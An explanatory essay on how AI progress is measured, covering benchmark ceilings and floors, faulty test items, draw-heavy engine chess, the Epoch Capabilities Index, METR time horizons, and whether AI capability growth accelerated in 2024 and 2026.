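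By November 2026, models on general release could solve problems that almost every strong contestant failed to solve. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports a test of three of them on a Codeforces problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. The winner submitted a correct solution after 110 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced one in 12.5 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. But the contestants had seven problems to solve and the models had only this one, and the testers checked the models' answers on their own computers instead of submitting them to Codeforces.

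### Did progress slow after o3?

The last 0.2 percentile points took at most about 19 months, from the announcement of o3 in December 2024 to the AtCoder final in July 2026. OpenAI's models were not good enough for the algorithm division in July 2025, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 final that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. If so, AI probably passed the best humans between January and July 2026, 13 to 19 months after o3 was announced. If the endpoint is the best student team instead, the last stretch took at most eight and a half months.

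The next table compares the pace of progress before and after o3, on the assumption that OpenAI's system had just reached the best human's Codeforces rating of 3,792 when it won the AtCoder final.

| Measure | GPT-4o to o3 (7 months) | o3 to best human (19 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile points a month | 12 | 0.01 |
| Places gained a month | 11,000 | 9 |
| Time to halve the rank | 25 days | 11 weeks |
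| Rating points a month | 270 | 56 |

A system at the 99.8th percentile has only 0.2 percentile points left to gain and fewer than 200 people left to pass, so progress measured by percentile or places gained seems to have almost stopped, whether or not it actually slowed. Raw scores don't show whether it slowed either, since each contest had different problems.

Rating is the most useful of the four scales here. Measured by rating, progress appears to have slowed to about a fifth of its earlier pace, but much of that slowdown comes from starting with GPT-4o, which was not the best AI programmer of its time. According to OpenAI's paper, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces by generating up to a million candidate solutions per problem. Google DeepMind announced it in December 2023, five months before GPT-4o came out. The 85th percentile is a rating of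 about 1,600 on 123gjweq2's figures. The best AI systems therefore gained about 1,100 points in the year before o3, or 90 a month, compared with 56 a month afterwards.

Even that difference could disappear, because the later pace was 82 points a month if AI drew level with the best human in January 2026 instead of July. OpenAI's large margin at AtCoder also suggests that its system was already well past the best human by July. The ratings therefore show that the rapid climb from GPT-4o to o3 did not continue, but they are only weak evidence that the best AI systems improved more slowly after o3 than before it.

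## Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

When a progress curve flattens, either AI is improving more slowly or it has reached the scale's ceiling, the level above which a test or contest cannot measure improvement. The two can look the same on a chart.

Each scale has its own kind of ceiling. Raw scores stop at full marks, or below that if some items are faulty. OpenAI's system reached full marks at the ICPC World Finals by solving all 12 problems. A percentile stops rising once AI outscores everyone in the comparison group. Ratings have no fixed maximum, but they bunch together when strong players mostly draw.

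### Faulty items and the true maximum

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the items on a test. A system that answers everything correctly will score 95%, because it loses the mark on every faulty item. If an AI system's score rises four points, from 90% to 94%, its real errors fall from 5% of the items to 1%.

Replacing 100% with the true maximum M corrects the log-odds for this, so that a score of s becomes log(s / (M − s)). The table shows how much the choice of M matters.

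| True maximum | Log-odds at 90% | Log-odds at 94% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.20 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| 96% | 2.71 | 3.85 | 1.14 |
| 95% | 2.89 | 4.54 | 1.65 |
| 94.5% | 3.00 | 5.24 | 2.24 |

Correcting for the faulty 5% triples the gain, from 0.55 to 1.65. But if the true maximum were half a point lower than estimated, the gain would be 2.24, so gains this close to the top are very uncertain unless someone has checked the items carefully.

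*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, the four-option exam described earlier, contain errors. The highest score a model can earn by knowing the answers is therefore about 93.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Between the two models, the gap to 100% shrank by 28%, but the gap to 93.5% shrank by more than half.

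SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has a similar fault. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflect how much of the relevant code a model saw in training. A score can therefore stall below 100% because of bad tests while the skill is still improving, or rise because the model has seen the code before when the skill hasn't improved.

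Strong models can help find the faulty items. Stronger models answer a sound item correctly more often than weaker ones do, so if they are marked wrong more often, the answer key may be wrong. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were faulty.

### Draws in engine chess

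If 95% of games end in draws, a player who wins all the others scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 17 Elo points. At 98% draws, the largest possible lead is 7 points.

Top chess engines are already in this range. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at 65–75% for elite human players and 95% for the best engines. Engines draw more often as they get stronger, even from the same starting positions. In a test reported in the forum thread *HERT book is drawish*, the engine Stockfish 11 drew 71% of 500 games against itself, and the later Stockfish 16.1 drew 94%. In 2025, Uski played two recent versions of Stockfish against each other without prepared openings (*Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*). They drew 98 of 100 games, and all 100 when they had twice as much time.

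At that point, accidents can decide who wins. *The future of computer chess tournaments* describes a 2023 speed championship in which all four programs were tied after 12 rounds. Technical problems or operator mistakes had decided most of the games that weren't drawn. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards recounts that a win from a clerical error helped him take the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players may consult engines.

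#### Unbalanced openings

Testers now often start engine games from positions in which one side, usually White, already has a clear advantage. Each engine plays both sides of every position, so neither benefits overall. For *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl took the first moves of games between people rated at least 2,200 and used an engine to select suitable positions. The table shows how Stockfish 16 did against another engine, Torch 1, in 1,000 games from each of three sets of positions.

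| Starting positions | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| White clearly ahead | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 |
| White further ahead | 425 | 356 | 219 | 73 |

The gap between the same two engines is 15 points when their games start from balanced positions and 85 when they start from unbalanced ones. If testers made that switch partway through a series, progress could seem to speed up more than fivefold.

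Unbalanced positions also have a ceiling. When White's advantage is too large, each engine wins with White and the pair of games is tied, so the lead in the last row shrinks even though draws are rarer. Kappe, in *UHO Draw Death?*, warned that such ties would become more common as engines improved. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, calculated a further limit in the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022). If strong engines never lose from the better side, the stronger one can do no better than win one game of each pair and draw the other, which gives a score of 75%, or a lead of about 190 points.

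The choice of openings can even reverse the trend in draws. In Stockfish's title matches at the Top Chess Engine Championship, draws fell from 81 games in 100 in 2019 to 36 in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The organisers deliberately pick openings on the edge between a win and a draw, as Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) explains, so the fall does not mean the engines had become more careless.

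#### Is it still the same skill?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis doubts that matches with unbalanced openings still measure skill at chess, because the engines would never have reached such positions by themselves and the weaker engine would have kept drawing from the normal start. Results from one tournament with these openings support the doubt. In *The Alternative Unofficial UHO 119th Amateur Series Division 1*, Modern Times recorded 303 wins for White and one for Black in 728 games, so the side with the worse position was in effect playing for a draw.

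Kaufman accepted the objection that unbalanced openings are "not real chess", but thought computer chess would die without them because the normal start leaves too little room for improvement. Both points are reasonable. Defending a bad position and winning a good one are part of chess, and Stockfish comes out ahead of Torch on every set, so tests from these openings are useful for ranking engines. But they are poor evidence of how much stronger one engine is, and their Elo gaps do not belong on the same chart as gaps from ordinary games.

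### Gains that seem to move to harder tasks

A ceiling on easy tasks can also make progress on hard ones look like a new development. One example is the apparent shift towards longer tasks in METR's data on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In the CurveShift study, Meng and colleagues grouped these tasks by how long they take people and compared the yearly rise in success rates before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. They then used a Rasch model to calculate the gains they would expect if only ability had risen.

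| Time the task takes people | Before (points a year) | After | After, predicted from ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Rising ability alone predicts most of both the apparent halt in the first row and the apparent acceleration in the last. Success rises fastest on tasks that models complete about half the time, and longer tasks move into that range as ability increases. The Rasch model correctly predicts that the fastest gains are on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes.

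The fitted model predicts almost twice the observed gain on tasks of one to four minutes, and too small a gain on the longest tasks. The extra gain on the longest tasks could be real, but METR's data cannot show whether it came from the AI models or from their scaffolds, the software that lets them use tools. Newer models usually run with newer scaffolds, and Meng and colleagues found only one newer model that had attempted the longest tasks with a scaffold that older models had also used.

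They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, where models attempt 1,055 programming problems without a scaffold. The extra 0.40 log-odds units that newer models gained on hard problems, mentioned earlier, come from this benchmark. The 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of problems, runs from 0.16 to 0.67.

That estimate assumes that success rises as sharply with ability on hard problems as on the others. If it rose about a fifth more sharply on hard problems, the effect would vanish, although in the data it appears to rise less sharply. The effect also depends heavily on OpenAI's models. Without them, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 before a small correction for bias. The strongest models probably made some extra progress on hard programming problems, but much less than the raw gains suggest.

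### Signs of a ceiling

Several signs suggest that a scale has run out:

- Several systems tie at or near the top score.
- The spread between the leading models shrinks until it is no larger than the measurement error.
- The error bars widen on scales that estimate ability from the hardest tasks a model can do. METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports.
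- The result depends on a few items. Adding or removing one task could have moved that estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.
- Most of the remaining errors turn out, on inspection, to be faults in the test.

Developers may also stop publishing the score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026, developers no longer published results on MMLU or the maths test MATH-500 for leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because a company may drop a test to save money or to hide a poor result.

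A shrinking spread between top models' scores is not enough by itself to tell a ceiling from a slowdown. Akhtar and colleagues divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then used e^(−R²) as an index. The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied scored at least 0.7.

On a test with 10,000 items, leading scores of 92% and 90% would give an index of 0.78, while scores of 52% and 50% would give 0.92, even though those models still get about half the items wrong. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and reserve "saturation" for models that are also near the highest score the test allows. The index can't distinguish the two, so a reader also needs to know how far the scores are from the true maximum.

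The index also depends on how test items are counted. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n items as if it had only √n, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. If all 10,000 items counted, the first index would fall from 0.78 to almost zero. Counting every item left the order of the benchmarks similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category.

### Measuring above the ceiling

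The most direct remedy is to add harder items, but this gets expensive when the tasks are long. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Adding items of the same difficulty helps separate models with similar scores, but it does not raise the ceiling. Keeping the questions secret may not help much either. Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation on private benchmarks than on public ones, though only four of their 60 were private.

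If nobody can make a harder test, analysts can remove faulty items and report error rates or log-odds instead of accuracy. This works only while systems make enough real errors to measure.

Systems that get full marks can still differ in the time or money they need. The Stockfish project says that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. That improvement would barely show in a match full of draws.

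A handicap can also make a one-sided contest close enough for results to vary. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave Stockfish 18 a hundredth of the time allowed to Houdini 6, which had reached the championship's title match in 2018. Stockfish still won by 65.5 points to 34.5, a lead of 111 Elo points.

All these remedies create a new scale, and the old human reference scores do not apply to it. To determine when AI passed a given human level on a harder test or under a time limit, someone has to test people under the same conditions.

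### Recognising a real slowdown

A real slowdown shows up on tests where AI still has room to improve. In this invented example, AI takes an easy test and a hard one, whose difficulties are three log-odds units apart. In one scenario its ability rises by one unit every year, and in the other it rises by one unit and then by only 0.2.

| Year | Easy test, steady progress | Easy test, slowdown | Hard test, steady progress | Hard test, slowdown |
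|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 73% | 55% |

Progress seems to slow in both cases on the easy test, where the final scores are only two points apart, compared with 18 points on the hard test. One hard test could be unusual in some other way, so evidence for a slowdown is stronger if gains in log-odds shrink on several tests at once, with scores well away from both ends of the scale and the same tools and computing budget each year.

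By this standard, MMLU scores flattened mostly because they neared the test's ceiling. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, but the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of academic knowledge, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

### The floor

The same problem hides early progress at the bottom of a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

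Steady progress looks like a breakthrough when AI scores first rise above a test's floor. Suppose a test has 50 equally difficult items, and AI's ability starts five log-odds units below their difficulty and rises one unit a year. The expected number of right answers is 0.3 at the start, then 0.9, 2.4, 6, 13 and 25 in the following years. A tester would probably see almost no progress for two years and then a rapid climb to half marks. This effect partly explains the jump from 0.3 to 21 points a year on the longest tasks in METR's data, since rising ability alone predicts 13.

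On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, a gain of 0.49 log-odds units under the usual formula, log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. With a floor F of 25% and a maximum M of 93.5%, the formula becomes log((s − F) / (M − s)), and the gain more than doubles to 1.15.

Easier items, more attempts and partial credit can all reveal progress near the floor. Without them, a test cannot show when AI entered the human range if weak human performers also score zero on it.

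## Scales built from many tests: capability indexes and time horizons

A single test can measure AI progress only between its floor and its ceiling, so a record covering many years has to combine several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon converts a model's results on a large set of tasks into a task length. Although both scales cover largely the same models, the index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have recently grown eight- to tenfold a year.

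### How the Epoch index works

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The link function σ turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Here it is the logistic curve, so the formula is the Rasch model described earlier with a slope added. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

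The slope measures the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which asks models to write unusual machine-learning programs, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
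| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Few models take all the same tests, so the fit relies on models whose tests overlap. Suppose every slope is 1. On an easy benchmark, the oldest model scores 50% and a newer one 88%, which puts the newer one two units higher. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the newest 73%, which puts the newest another two units higher. The newest model is therefore four units above the oldest, though the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the oldest model would score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

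This chain depends on the slopes. If the slope of the hard benchmark were 2, the second step would be one unit instead of two. Comparing the slopes of two benchmarks requires at least two models tested on both. If those models are one log-odds unit apart on the first benchmark and two apart on the second, the second benchmark has twice the slope.

Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One index point is a twentieth of the gap between these two models. Because the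 zero is arbitrary, the ratio of 150 to 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The founding paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Among models that set a record at release, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The trend was roughly linear, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. A year's progress was about the same as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the current scale, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor.

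Anthropic maintains its own version of the index. In a chart discussed in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 153 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview about 161 in April. These scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results connect them to the public ones.

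### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, using a procedure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. AI agents then attempt each task several times.

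For each model, METR fits this curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each model has its own fitted h and β. The curve has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. But difficulty comes from human working time instead of AI scores, and the slope β varies by model instead of by test.

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80%:

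80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and only half an hour when β is 0.5.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

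By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) included new, harder tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

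### A line and an explosion from similar progress

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability numbers could predict METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and used the others to check it. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

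The next table applies the formula to OpenAI models from the founding paper and shows how far each had moved from GPT-4 toward GPT-5 on the two scales.

| Model | Capability C | Share of the distance, in capability | Predicted horizon | Share of the distance, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0% | 4 minutes | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 16% | 7 minutes | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 47% | 23 minutes | 11% |
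| o1 | 2.28 | 65% | 46 minutes | 24% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 87% | 108 minutes | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100% | 181 minutes | 100% |

GPT-4.5 was almost halfway to GPT-5 in capability but only a ninth of the way in time horizon, measured in minutes. Every gain of 0.19 capability units doubles the predicted horizon, whatever its starting length. This gain equals about five points on the current index, which matches the figure Epoch AI gives for when the index launched. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 a year and doubles about every four months.

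The same progress therefore looks like a straight line on a chart of the index and like exponential growth on a chart of horizons in hours. On a logarithmic axis, the horizons also form a roughly straight line. The conversion from index to horizon is only approximate for any one model. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, about a third longer than METR measured.

### Are the steps equal?

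Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, may not be linear in index points.

In the August 2026 essay discussed earlier, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis disputes the claim of equal steps. He argues that the link function fixes the intervals, so they are an assumption of the model, not a finding. The effect is easiest to see by comparing three link functions. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 88.1%, and its successor's reaches 98.2%.

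| Link function | First step | Second step | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal curve | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cauchy curve, which has thick tails | 2.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |

The same two gains look like steady progress, a slight slowdown or a sixfold acceleration, depending on the curve. The choice of curve matters much less in the middle of the scale. Steps from 50% to 62% and from 62% to 73% are equal on the logistic curve, but differ by about 3% on the normal curve and about 19% on the Cauchy curve. A capability index can draw on tests of many difficulties, so most models have some scores in this middle range.

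Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. He found that index values correlated at about 0.97 with the models' ranks alone, so the overall pattern depends little on the exact gaps between models.

He thinks a more serious problem is the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in centre and steepness. Under this assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% represents about the same gain in capability as one from 88% to 95%, whatever the test. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, making the index an ordinal scale.

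Time horizons rest on a similar curve and on the further assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person.

Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tested that second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve relating how long a task takes humans to how difficult it is for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

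Lewis also objects to using the raw horizon, rather than its logarithm, as a measure of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that step would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them.

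This is a good reason to prefer the logarithm as a measure of skill, but a weaker one for measuring what the work is worth, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis also considers that reading, but points out that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work.

### A better result with a shorter horizon

The choice of link function visibly changes the estimated horizons of the strongest models. In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on the method of analysis. The published figures were about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%.

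METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The logistic curve causes this because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model succeeds at only 90% of the tasks where a steep curve predicts 99.9%, those few failures count heavily against the steep curve, and the best fit is a shallower one. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end, so the shallow curve stayed above 50% up to longer task lengths. Once METR removed the short failures, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

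A model can therefore do better on some tasks and no worse on any, yet get a shorter 50% horizon. METR found a substantial fall in the horizon only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task suite, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between the best models.

Other choices also moved the estimate, mostly downwards:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
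|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | Falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Falls by roughly 25–40%, with great uncertainty |

Almost all of the drop from excluding public tasks came from a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on several of them, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most of these changes leave the estimate within METR's published interval, but that interval is very wide. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

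Task lengths are uncertain because people differ in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

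The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task length is overestimated by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people tended to do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

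Ho and colleagues also fitted two straight lines to their index instead of one. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times as fast. METR's horizons had shown a similar change, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the method used to detect such breaks still detected one 38% of the time on average.

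Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the finding on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index built from maths benchmarks and another built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and compared how well they predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described the first three measures, with reasoning models progressing two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

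Lewis argues that part of the 2024 acceleration may come from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most tested those models' strengths: maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks also discriminate more sharply between models. Their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024, and about twice as steep when he removed a penalty in the fit that holds slopes down.

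The slope matters because a gain in capability equals the gain in log-odds divided by the slope. If the true slopes of the newer benchmarks are twice those of the older ones, but the fitted slopes are only 1.5 times as large, the fit exaggerates gains on the newer benchmarks by a third. In the simplest case, where all the later progress comes from newer benchmarks and all the earlier progress from older ones, correcting this would reduce the acceleration from 1.95 times to about 1.5 times.

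METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. About a quarter are very short, and most of the rest require many such actions in a row. As with the all-or-nothing scores described earlier, a small improvement on each action produces a large improvement on the whole task. METR's trend speeds up at about the point where models run out of short tasks to improve on and start improving on the longer ones.

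Lewis and Epoch interpret the cross-checks differently. Lewis treats WeirdML as somewhat like a control, because it is a single benchmark with a gentle slope and its trend did not accelerate. Only one part of the maths index predates 2024, and that part has a slope 30–40% lower than the later parts, so the maths index could share the distortion. Epoch suggests instead that WeirdML shows no acceleration because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

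Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive. The three measures agree, but they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be, because they all consist largely of maths and programming and all use a logistic curve. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes might have made horizons grow unusually fast while models were passing through it, but it can't explain why horizons kept doubling at least as fast after passing 30 minutes. Some acceleration in maths and programming is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

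### Anthropic's pace in index points

The same issue affects a prominent claim in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company's progress had sped up to about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the comparison covers well-specified tasks, the earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

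The main public evidence is the slope of Anthropic's own index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

A finding that AI progress has sped up is partly a claim about index points per year. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year until it reaches 150 and by 30 points a year after that. If each point above 150 stood for half as much capability as a point below it, progress would have been steady. Rescaling the index this way would leave every ranking unchanged, and only the assumptions about the link function rule it out.

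The speedup estimated from the same scores also depends on where the break is placed. In Anthropic's figures from April 2026, reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the break is at Opus 4.5. If it is at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

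Time horizons offer a rough check. If five index points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 30 points a year would mean that horizons double every two months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that was for public models, and the estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased ones, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

METR based its conclusion on both the index and the eleven weeks its staff spent at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data on computing power and the use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how well supported the conclusion would be without the index.

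Forecasts about self-improving AI also depend on these units. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a higher index means more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the index further. Whether the loop speeds up depends partly on how many index points a given amount of research adds. If points at the top of the scale stand for less capability than points lower down, research could seem to be getting more productive when it is not.

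### Where people stand on the two scales

The Epoch index has no human reference point because it is fitted only to AI models. An analyst could give people the benchmarks and solve the formula for C, but different benchmarks might give different answers. For example, with the slopes given earlier, a person who scores 72% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI would have an index value of about 157 on WeirdML and 150 on ARC-AGI. This seven-point gap is about half a year of progress at the pace in the founding paper. It arises because people and AI models find different things difficult, so a person may not have a single index value.

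Time horizons are measured in human working time, but they don't mark a human level either. A task counts as two hours long if the skilled people who completed it took about two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon fails about half of such tasks, and the people who were timed also failed some tasks. Lewis cites an estimate that the testers' own time horizon was about an hour and a half. GPT-5 had passed that figure in 2025, but that doesn't show it was a better software engineer than the testers.

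The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR compares its testers to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start. Lewis cites findings that METR's regular engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on maintenance tasks from METR's own code. If those engineers had set the task lengths, horizons on such tasks would be about a tenth as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference equals about a year of progress.

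Placing AI relative to people requires comparing their results on the same tasks, and the answer varies by task. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

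## Testing whether a scale's steps are equal

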